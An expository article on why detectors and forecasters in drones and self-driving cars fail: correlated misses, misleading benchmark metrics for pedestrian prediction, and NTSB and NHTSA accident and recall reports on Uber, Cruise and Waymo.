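Suppose that nine in ten intruders are easy to detect, with a recall of 0.97, and the rest are hard, with a recall of 0.34. The overall recall is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.907, as before. But the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.0016, or about 1 in 640, which is more than thirty million times higher than the figure for independent misses. In the most extreme case, the detector always finds 90.7% of intruders and never finds the others, so the chance of ten misses in a row is 9.3%.

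These three detectors would get the same recall on a test set of separate images. Write $q$ for the probability of a miss in one image, which differs from one encounter to another. If misses are independent within an encounter, the chance of $n$ misses in a row is the average of $q^n$ over all encounters, and

$$\mathbb{E}[q^n] \geq \left(\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^n$$

The two sides are equal only if $q$ is the same in every encounter. As $n$ grows, the hardest encounters, even if rare, account for nearly all of the long runs. Engineers need video of whole encounters to measure those runs.

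Encounters below the horizon are a known difficulty for ViSafe, but a detector may also be weak in conditions that nobody has identified. *AutoODD* (2025) describes a search for such conditions in AirTrack, because some failures may appear only under particular combinations of weather, light and background. A language model creates images from templates based on real aviation footage, and the software animates them with recorded aircraft tracks and then runs AirTrack on the result.

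Sensors that don't use neural networks can also make errors that are correlated over time. Katz and colleagues note that this happens when an airliner estimates another aircraft's bearing from its radio replies. These errors don't average out over a few readings, so a filter that assumes independent errors will underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

### Detected too late, or detected and still too close

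An encounter can fail if the detector misses the intruder throughout, if it detects the intruder too late to avoid it, or if the aircraft makes a manoeuvre that doesn't work.

At the speeds in the AVOIDDS encounters, a detector has to find the other aircraft early. Climbing 100 feet takes 4 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, a vertical rate that the collision avoidance system on airliners can call for. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 65 metres per second each close 520 metres in that time. An NMAC begins at 152 metres, so if the aircraft start at the same altitude, the climb has to begin about 670 metres out. This leaves out the time needed to reach the full climb rate. Katz and colleagues report that the airliner system assumes a pilot takes five seconds to respond, which would add another 650 metres if a pilot had to carry out the manoeuvre.

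Judging by the distribution of distances that Smyers and colleagues used, only about 15% of the Cessnas and King Airs and 35% of the Boeings in the test images were more than 670 metres away. Recall was 0.983 within 150 metres, 0.960 from 150 to 500 metres, and 0.818 beyond 500 metres. The overall recall of 0.907 therefore comes mostly from aircraft so close that a first detection would be too late for this climb.

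Late detection probably did not cause most of the NMACs, because the Boeing was easier to detect than the King Air but no safer to meet. The main detector missed 1.2% of Boeings in the test images, compared with 10.3% of King Airs. In the encounters, alerts were active 28% of the time with the Boeing and 16% with the King Air, so the system must usually have detected the Boeing earlier or more steadily. Yet 14.1% of the Boeing encounters ended in an NMAC, compared with 13.2% of the King Air encounters, a difference small enough to be chance.

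Encounters with the Boeing were thus not measurably safer than those with the King Air, even though the detector performed better on the Boeing. The most likely explanation is that many of the remaining NMACs came from the controller, or from encounters it could not resolve by climbing or descending. Running the same encounters with a perfect detector would show how many, but Smyers and colleagues report no such run. The 14.3% therefore does not measure the harm caused by misses.

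The simulation of Amazon's delivery drone gives clearer evidence of how the manoeuvre affects collisions, because Callari and colleagues ran two avoidance policies on the same encounters with the same random detection errors. One policy steered away from the predicted passing point, and the other steered away from the plane of greatest uncertainty. The drone collided under both policies in 25 encounters, which are the ones most likely to involve an intruder detected too late or not at all. In another 65 encounters, it collided under only one policy, so the choice of manoeuvre decided the outcome.

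The risk ratio also depended heavily on the type of intruder. Hot-air balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance, and the drone hit only one of them under each policy. Without the balloons, the better policy's risk ratio rises from 3.5% to 8.0% (33 collisions out of 414), and the simpler policy's rises from 8.3% to 19.3%. Callari and colleagues did not weight the encounters by how common each type of aircraft is, and they recommend using the separate ratios to judge an airspace with a different mix of traffic.

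### Training on the misses that matter

Ordinary training does not account for whether a miss can affect the outcome of an encounter. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) proposed a training method that does. It starts with a *risk function*, $\rho(s, \epsilon)$, which estimates how badly an encounter will end if the detector makes error $\epsilon$ in situation $s$. For an aircraft detector, $\epsilon$ is 0 if it detects the intruder and 1 if it misses. The situation includes the difference in altitude and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An encounter counts as worse the closer the aircraft are in altitude when that time runs out.

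To calculate the risk, the researchers needed to know how often the detector would miss in later images. They ran an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images and fitted a model of its detection rate at each altitude difference and time. They then worked backwards from the end of the encounter, one second at a time, combining this model with the known behaviour of the controller. The importance of detecting the intruder in a given situation is the difference between two risks:

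$$w(s) = \rho(s, 1) - \rho(s, 0)$$

A simplified encounter shows how this weight changes with the time left. Suppose the intruder is at the ownship's altitude, the detector gets one image a second, and the ownship starts climbing at 8 metres per second as soon as it detects the intruder. It needs 50 metres of vertical separation, the limit that Corso and colleagues used. With 3 seconds left, a first detection allows a climb of only 24 metres, so the encounter fails whether or not the detector misses. With 7 seconds left, a first detection allows a climb of 56 metres, but one a second later allows only 48, so the encounter fails if the detector misses at this moment and has not already detected the intruder.

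With 20 seconds left, a miss does little harm, because the detector has 13 more chances before it is too late. If misses were independent, the ordinary detector, with its recall of 0.38, would miss all 13 with a probability of $0.62^{13}$, or about 0.2%. The weight is therefore highest when there is just enough time left to avoid the collision.

Corso and colleagues added the risk function to the error formula, so that the formula penalised low confidence more in situations where a detection would greatly reduce the risk. They also generated more training images in situations with a high weight and fewer elsewhere, keeping the total at 10,000. They then tested each version of the detector in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. The NMAC threshold was 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically.

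Changing the error formula alone helped slightly. Changing the images alone cut NMACs by 33%, and changing both cut them by 37%. On a separate set of test images, recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79. The improved detector missed about as many aircraft as before on those images, but fewer of its misses in the encounters came when they could do harm. The steady precision also suggests that the detector did not achieve this by reporting more false alarms.

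The researchers can make the risk function more cautious by averaging over only the worst outcomes. They tested different levels of caution on a simpler task, in which a network monitors a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Training with the risk function raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to as many as 492 out of 500, but too much caution reduced the benefit. They suspect that if the calculation always assumes the worst, some failures look inevitable whatever the network does, and training then doesn't reward accuracy.

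Corso and colleagues state that their methods "do not represent safety guarantees" and that the detectors need further testing. One reason is that the risk function assumes the chance of a miss depends only on the present situation. The fitted model has no term for haze or background, so it can't represent an intruder that stays hard to detect for the whole encounter. It therefore probably underestimates the risk of a miss at 20 seconds, when a collision would require many more misses in a row.

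The method also assumes that false alarms affect only efficiency, not safety. This may be wrong, because in Amazon's simulation the avoidance manoeuvre itself caused some of the collisions. In those cases the drone was responding to aircraft that were present in the simulation, but a false alarm can also send a drone into the path of something it would not otherwise have hit.

### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

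Companies have also flown detect-and-avoid systems recently, but their announcements contain little relevant to camera detectors. Reliable Robotics said it had completed flight tests under an FAA contract, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*. Its system uses ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance logic on today's airliners, and is meant to help remote pilots keep larger uncrewed aircraft clear of other traffic. The company flew scripted encounters around a California airport. It says the flights further validated how ACAS X changes its behaviour near airports, and that it has given the data to the committees that write the technical standards.

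Vigilant Aerospace also uses ACAS X, in a system that finds other aircraft by their radio broadcasts and, in a larger version, by radar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* relays the company's account of test flights in which the system detected nearby aircraft, projected their paths and generated avoidance commands. Neither company's account includes the number of encounters, misses or near collisions, so readers can't calculate a risk ratio from them.

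Research on cameras continues, mostly in simulation. In *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques*, Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues (2026) feed the intruder's position in the image directly to a second network, which learns by trial and error how to manoeuvre. The system therefore doesn't need to estimate distance from the image. The second network still depends on the detector to find the intruder, and the evidence comes from simulated encounters.

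A few well-chosen flights could give useful information. If the true violation rate were 30% or more, nine encounters without a violation would happen less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10% in the same way takes 29 such encounters. These numbers apply only if the encounters are a fair sample of the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, including intruders below the horizon.

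## Why is it hard to predict what a person is about to do?

Even a detector that finds every pedestrian does not predict what each of them will do next. Researchers divide that prediction into two tasks. Classification predicts whether a person will cross in front of the car, and trajectory forecasting predicts the path they will take. Networks get respectable scores on both, but the scores depend heavily on who is in the test data and on what the filming car was doing. They are a poor guide to how well a network will work once its output is used to steer a car.

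### Labels for something nobody can see

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) uses "intention" only for a pedestrian's wish to cross the road, as distinct from the act of crossing. It notes that most papers on "intention prediction" predict the act instead.

Most of the training and test data comes from two collections of video recorded by cameras inside cars. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) introduced the older collection, JAAD, which has 346 short clips. The newer collection, PIE, has over six hours of daytime driving in downtown Toronto, along with the car's measured speed.

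Each intention label in *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) is the average of 15 answers, on a five-point scale, to the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Viewers saw about three seconds of video that stopped before any crossing began, with an arrow marking the pedestrian. Five people in a laboratory rated all 1,842 pedestrians, and online workers added ten ratings for each, for a total of 27,630.

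The researchers report very high agreement: 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 is perfect. These figures describe the average of five or ten raters, not a single rater. The standard conversion for an average of $k$ raters is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

which gives about 0.87 for one laboratory rater and only 0.57 for one online rater. Averaging makes the labels stable, but it can't correct a mistake that all the viewers share. To check for that, someone would have to stop the pedestrians and ask them.

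The raters judged that 1,410 of the 1,842 people wanted to cross, but only 512 of those crossed in front of the car. A network that reproduced the raters' judgements perfectly would therefore be right in only 36% of its warnings that someone was about to step out. Only two people crossed after the raters had judged that they didn't want to, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Raters who said yes equally often but at random would have missed about 120 of the people who crossed, so people evidently get useful information from a pedestrian's posture and position.

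JAAD's intention labels are based on much less evidence. Rasouli and Kotseruba considered them too biased to use, explaining that JAAD's annotators marked bystanders as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to.

Networks have trouble matching even the better labels. When Rasouli and Kotseruba sorted PIE's ratings into "wants to cross", "unsure" and "doesn't want to cross", 75.4% of the test samples fell into the first group. The four networks they tested were right on 70% to 76% of the samples, so a program that always answered "wants to cross" would have matched or beaten three of them. The networks' average accuracy across the three groups, with each group counting equally, was between 41% and 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

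### How well can a network predict a crossing?

A prediction about whether someone will cross is easier to score, because the video shows whether she does. But early papers tested their networks in different ways, and about half included images from after the crossing had begun. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos set a common protocol in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* to make results comparable. The network receives 16 images, about half a second of video, and the last image comes one to two seconds before the person starts to cross. For someone who never crosses, the one to two seconds are counted back from the last image in which she is visible.

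The table shows results for the best network that Kotseruba and colleagues designed themselves. The counts of people come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022). The last column is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | People who cross | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Network's accuracy | Chance of ranking a crosser higher |
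|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 512 of 1,842 | 72% | 87% | 0.86 |
| JAAD, mostly people trying to cross | 402 of 648 | 62% | 58% | 0.50 |
| JAAD, with all bystanders | 490 of 2,580 | 81% | 85% | 0.86 |

The third column covers each whole dataset and the fourth only its test part, so small differences between the two columns mean little. The difference between the two versions of JAAD is much larger. The network did no better than guessing on the version where most people want to cross, but its ranking score rose to 0.86 on the version that adds pedestrians far from the road.

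Part of the improvement could come from having more training data, since the smaller version of JAAD has only 324 people to learn from. But Kotseruba and colleagues compared three networks of different designs and found that the extra bystanders made them better at recognising people who stayed on the pavement and worse at predicting which pedestrians would cross. Among the pedestrians who did cross, the share that all three networks got wrong rose from 3% to 10%, and the share that all three got right fell from 69% to 40%.

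Accuracy also falls as the network predicts further ahead. On PIE, it fell by up to 20% as the warning time grew from one second to two. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop, so it would need the less accurate two-second prediction.

A network's prediction can also change from one moment to the next. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested this by following each pedestrian through successive half-second samples. PedFormer, the best network on PIE, had an accuracy of 91% when they averaged over each person's samples. When they counted a prediction as correct only if the network was right on every sample of that person, accuracy fell to 80%. A car whose forecast keeps changing may brake, release the brake and brake again, which would confuse both the pedestrian and the driver behind.

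Newer networks are still tested the same way. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) calls JAAD and PIE the most popular datasets for the task and notes that PIE shows only Toronto in clear weather. Its successor, *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), follows the protocol of Kotseruba and colleagues and uses the version of JAAD that includes bystanders. A higher score on that version may again come mostly from correct predictions about people who were never going to cross. Checking this would require separate results for people near the road.

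### Stop or cross: the trouble with averages

A trajectory forecast contains more information than a yes or no, because a planner needs to know where the person will be and when. The usual measures of error are distances. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$ and $p_t$ is the true one, the *average displacement error* (ADE) and *final displacement error* (FDE) over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert$$

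Suppose the woman at the kerb is equally likely to wait or to cross at 1.5 metres per second. After one, two, three and four seconds, she will be 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 metres into the road if she crosses, and still at 0 metres if she waits. The average of the two positions at each time is 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 metres.

| Forecast | ADE if she waits | ADE if she crosses |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 0 m | 3.75 m |
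| She crosses | 3.75 m | 0 m |
| Average of the two paths | 1.875 m | 1.875 m |
| Both paths, scored by the better one | 0 m | 0 m |
| Both paths, scored by their mean error | 1.875 m | 1.875 m |

The averaged forecast has the pedestrian walking into the road at half her normal speed, which she won't do whether she waits or crosses. If she waits, the car brakes unnecessarily. If she crosses, after four seconds she is 3 metres further on than forecast, perhaps in the gap the car was going to drive through.

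Training can lead a network to exactly this forecast. A common error formula squares each distance, and the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. With a 30% chance of crossing, that forecast puts her 1.8 metres into the road after four seconds. Training on plain distance instead doesn't solve the problem. The forecast "she waits" then has the lowest expected ADE of any single path, 1.125 metres against 1.575 for the weighted average, but it leaves out the crossing altogether.

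Networks can avoid both outcomes by producing several forecasts. Researchers usually score these with *best-of-k*, which counts only the path closest to the truth among the $k$ paths the network outputs. *CAMNet* (2025), which forecasts the movement of vehicles, uses $k = 6$ and describes this as standard practice. In the example, a network that outputs both paths gets a perfect score, which is partly deserved because it has identified both possibilities. But it gets the same score whether it gives crossing a probability of 1% or 99%, even though the car has to act before anyone knows which path is right.

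A program can even do well on this score without looking at the woman. It could always output the same six steady-speed paths, ending 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 metres into the road. If she walks at any steady speed up to 1.5 metres per second, one of those paths ends within 0.6 metres of her. CAMNet counts a forecast as a miss only if it is off by more than 2 metres, so the program would have no misses at these speeds.

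*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead scores the average error of 20 forecasts, because the best one may be merely "lucky". This removes the reward for guessing widely, but the last row of the table shows that two sensible paths can have the same average error as a useless path between them. Measuring the probabilities that the network assigns to the paths would separate the two cases. The choice of score also matters outside benchmarks. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to draw safety margins around a path, and it measures errors from the closest forecast.

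### A rule with no training at all

A simple rule beat several elaborate networks on these measures. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) took a pedestrian's last two recorded positions and assumed that she would keep the same speed and direction. They tested this rule on two well-known datasets, ETH and UCY, which contain 1,950 pedestrians filmed in five places such as university campuses and shopping streets. Every method received 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained the networks on four places and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each place.

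| Method | Forecasts per person | Mean ADE | Mean FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED (neural network) | 1 | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM (neural network) | 1 | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Constant velocity with random directions | best of 20 | 0.28 m | 0.56 m |
| Social GAN (neural network) | best of 20 | 0.32 m | 0.60 m |
| SoPhie (neural network) | best of 20 | 0.54 m | 1.15 m |

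For the fourth row, the researchers produced 20 forecasts by turning the straight path by random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. These angles contain no information about the pedestrian, yet they cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres under best-of-20 scoring.

The averages depend a lot on one of the five places, outside a hotel, where people mostly walked at right angles to the main direction in the other four. Networks had learned the usual direction from their training data, which made their predictions worse at the hotel. One basic network had an ADE of 2.91 metres there, against 0.27 for the rule. Without the hotel, the rule and RED have almost the same average ADE, at 0.42 and 0.43 metres. Social GAN had a lower ADE than the randomised rule in three of the five places. So the rule did better largely because it still worked in an unfamiliar place, as a car's predictions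 must in a new city.

Schöller and colleagues also examined what information the networks were using. Removing the older part of a pedestrian's track did not make the forecasts worse, and adding the tracks of nearby people did not improve them. They concluded that interactions between pedestrians were too complex for these networks to predict and rarely changed anyone's path much.

Networks have since done better. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a large language model to write and improve simple forecasting rules, which beat every hand-made rule on the same datasets and some older networks. But MoFlow, a recent network, had a lower average error than the evolved rules. These comparisons use best-of-20 scoring, so they don't show whether a planner would have received the right forecast.

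The constant-velocity rule is also least accurate when a car most needs an accurate prediction. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) found it a reasonable approximation for most people who kept walking or kept standing, but not for those who switched from one to the other. A benchmark that averages errors over everyone can still rank the rule above a network that predicts these switches better. Suppose that 95 of 100 people carry on as before and 5 step into the road. If the rule is wrong by 0.3 metres for the 95 and by 3.75 metres for the 5, its mean error is 0.47 metres. A network that is wrong by 0.5 metres for the 95 and by 1 metre for the 5 has a mean error of 0.53 metres. The rule gets the better score, although only the network would have made the car slow down.

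### When a small change in the track matters

Engineers often test a network by changing its input slightly and checking whether the output stays the same. This makes sense for an image of an aircraft, because altering a few pixels doesn't turn the aircraft into something else. It is less clear what the output should be after a slight change in a person's movements.

The constant-velocity rule illustrates the difficulty because it magnifies small errors in its input. Its last forecast position is the latest recorded position plus twelve times the latest step. If the latest position is wrong by 5 centimetres, the forecast for 4.8 seconds ahead is wrong by 13 × 5 = 65 centimetres. Smoothing the input can reduce this error, but a standing person who is about to cross may first lean forward by the same 5 centimetres, and a forecaster that smooths out that movement as noise will react late.

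Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, reports an experiment in which this distinction made a large difference. The network used a person's movement to determine whether they were reaching for something or assembling it, so that a robot could work beside them. An algorithm searched for small changes to recorded movements that would change the network's answer. One training method added the changed movements to the training data with their old labels, on the assumption that a small change can't alter what the person is doing. After 5,000 rounds of training, the network trained this way was 58.5% accurate, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training.

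In the second method, a human expert checked the labels of the changed movements, and accuracy reached 92.0%. The two methods also searched for new examples differently, so the expert's checks may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. The first method probably failed because some of the changed movements had crossed the border between reaching and assembling, which made their old labels wrong. A forecaster that never responds to small changes would make the same mistake with a pedestrian at a kerb, where a small movement can signal a change in intent.

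### Do better forecasts make for better driving?

Forecast error does not reliably rank networks by how well a car drives with them. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this in a simulator with cars, cyclists and pedestrians on maps of real streets. They paired eight forecasting methods, from constant velocity to large networks, with two different planners. In each experiment, they ran each method through 50 scenarios and gave it a driving score that combined safety, speed and smoothness.

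Prediction errors measured on recorded data did not predict the driving score. With the more advanced planner, methods with larger errors tended to drive slightly better, a result the researchers dismissed as having no realistic basis. When they measured the errors during the simulated drives instead, methods with lower error tended to drive better. They estimated that the change from recorded data to simulated driving accounted for 77% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving score with the simpler planner, and 70% with the advanced one.

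Computing speed also affected driving scores. The advanced planner needs many forecasts for every decision, and the constant-velocity rule takes about 1 millisecond, while a large network called HiVT took 24. In real time, the rule scored 0.753 and HiVT scored 0.616. When the simulator was slowed down to allow thirty times as much computing, the rule scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753. Faster computers should therefore remove most of HiVT's disadvantage.

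The evidence is suggestive but limited. Eight methods are a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the simulated road users followed their own motion model. The safety part of the score was the share of time the car was within 1 metre of anyone, and a high speed score could offset a poor safety score. The link may also be stronger on simpler roads. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes ordinary displacement error as often sufficient where road users interact little, as on motorways, and combines it with other measures elsewhere.

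### People react to the car

Recorded data and live driving differ because people respond to what the car does. In a recording, the woman at the kerb reacted to a human driver who may have slowed down for her. A self-driving car that uses a different forecast may keep its speed, and then the recording doesn't show what she would do.

Suppose a pedestrian has a 90% chance of crossing if an approaching car slows and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A car that forecasts she will cross slows down, and a car that forecasts she will wait drives on. Either forecast is correct nine times out of ten, but when the first is wrong, the car has slowed for someone who stays where she is, and when the second is wrong, she steps out in front of a car that hasn't slowed.

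Recorded data alone can't show the difference. If human drivers slowed in 30% of such encounters, she would cross in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the recordings. A network trained to match that figure would be wrong whether or not the car slows.

Similarly, in the PIE test samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba used, 79% of the pedestrians crossed when the car was standing still, but fewer than 4% did when it was travelling at over 30 km/h. Some of this difference is due to traffic lights, because people cross in front of cars waiting at red lights. PedFormer's average precision fell from 0.950 with the car stationary to 0.163 above 30 km/h. Random guessing would have scored about 0.79 and 0.04, so much of the drop comes from crossings being rarer at higher speeds. Even so, most of PedFormer's warnings above 30 km/h would be false unless it were set to warn less often, which would make it miss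 many crossings.

Several of these networks also take the car's own speed as an input, which improves their predictions on recorded data. In a self-driving car, this could create a loop in which the network uses the car's own decision as evidence about the pedestrian. When the car slows, the network raises its estimate that the pedestrian will cross, and the car slows further. The estimate falls if the car keeps its speed, which gives the car less reason to brake. This could happen without any programming error, and a test on recordings would not reveal it.

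One answer is to forecast what the pedestrian will do for each manoeuvre the car might choose. The advanced planner in the study by Tran and colleagues does this with a model of how others react. Such a model is hard to check because each recording contains only one choice by the driver. Comparing encounters where drivers slowed down with those where they didn't can mislead, since drivers slow down for a reason, perhaps because the pedestrian already looked ready to cross. A controlled experiment would have to vary the car's behaviour at random around real people, which is hard to do safely except at low speed.

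### Pilots have intentions too

Drone systems usually assume, as ViSafe does, that the intruder will keep flying straight, so they don't have to predict intent. This assumption is more reasonable for an aircraft than for a pedestrian, because an aeroplane can't stop or turn on the spot. But pilots turn to follow a route, line up with a runway or avoid traffic they have seen.

The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. In a standard-rate turn, an aircraft changes heading by 3 degrees a second. At speed $v$ and turn rate $\omega$ (in radians per second), its sideways distance from the straight path after time $t$ is

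$$y = \frac{v}{\omega}\,(1-\cos \omega t)$$

For a light aircraft at 60 metres per second, this comes to 39 metres after 5 seconds and 154 metres after 10. The second figure is just over 500 feet, the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. A turn that starts ten seconds before the aircraft meet can therefore prevent a predicted collision or cause one that was not predicted.

The drone can correct its forecast as the turn develops, but it can't recover the time already spent on the wrong manoeuvre. An intruder that starts to turn five seconds before the closest approach moves sideways about as far as Amazon's delivery drone does to avoid it. If the intruder turns towards the side that the drone has chosen, it can cancel all the separation gained by the manoeuvre.

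Such a turn is most likely when the pilot has noticed the drone and is trying to avoid it. Collision avoidance equipment on airliners coordinates by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends, but a non-cooperative aircraft can't take part in that exchange. The drone then has the same problem as the car at the kerb, because the pilot's next move may depend on what the drone does first.

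## What have accidents shown about failures of prediction?

Benchmarks measure a forecast's error, but not how a car acted on the forecast. The best evidence of that is a small number of accident reports and recall filings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines a probable cause. A company that recalls its driving software must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The company writes that description, so it is not an independent finding.

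A crash can start with a failure to detect an object, classify it, forecast its movement or plan a response. It can also start when the person supervising the system fails to step in. In several of the cases below, the car detected the object in good time but forecast its movement wrongly.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected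 her 0.4 seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it forecast she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Nowhere, or along the lane to the left |
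| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software made these forecasts by combining an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An unknown object got no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

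Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her stored positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it had no record of her walking, so it usually forecast that she would stay still, although she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The lost positions explain only some of the wrong forecasts. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept her in the same class long enough to use her recent positions again. It still forecast that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because that was the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle.

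Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because it gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The constant-velocity rule from the previous section, applied to an unbroken track, would probably have predicted her path.

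Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators for this, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

A correct forecast could have come quite late and still prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to $a = 7$ metres per second squared and let it build up at no more than $j = 5$ metres per second cubed, so full braking took $t_r = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to reach. From speed $v$, the stopping distance under these limits is

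$$d = v\,t_r - \frac{j\,t_r^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2} j\,t_r^2\right)^2}{2a}$$

which comes to about 42 metres at the car's speed of 19.9 metres per second. The recorded speeds put the car about 48 metres from the point of impact with 2.5 seconds to go. It could therefore just have stopped if the software had forecast the crossing then. A second later, only about 28 metres remained.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its planning rules delayed the response. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits, the software held back its braking for one second and did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software was not designed to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a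 gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the forecast, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and found that Uber had not adequately managed the software's known inability to predict such a crossing.

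Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

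After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. The company replayed the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. It reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The version contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much difference keeping past positions would have made on its own.

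### A bus with a hidden front and a pickup facing backwards

Five years later, on 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed.

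The software forecast that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear would follow it. The rear section was in plain view and slowing, but the car began to brake too late. Keeping track of something the sensors can no longer detect is normally useful, but the software gave that stored information more weight than current sensor measurements. Uber's software made nearly the opposite error with Herzberg, discarding her past positions while she was still in view.

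Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and installed a correction two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise reported no other collisions from this fault.

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving along the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

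In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed both collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's movement. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that the forecast was wrong because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions. Vehicles usually travel the way they face, and a towed vehicle usually follows directly behind the one pulling it, but this pickup did neither. The collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

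The second collision matters more than the damage because both Waymo cars ran the same faulty software, whereas two human drivers might have judged the strange vehicle differently. Any of the 444 recalled vehicles could have made the same mistake if it had met the tow truck. An unusual object that stays on the road can therefore cause several collisions before engineers hear about the first.

### Too sure of the other driver

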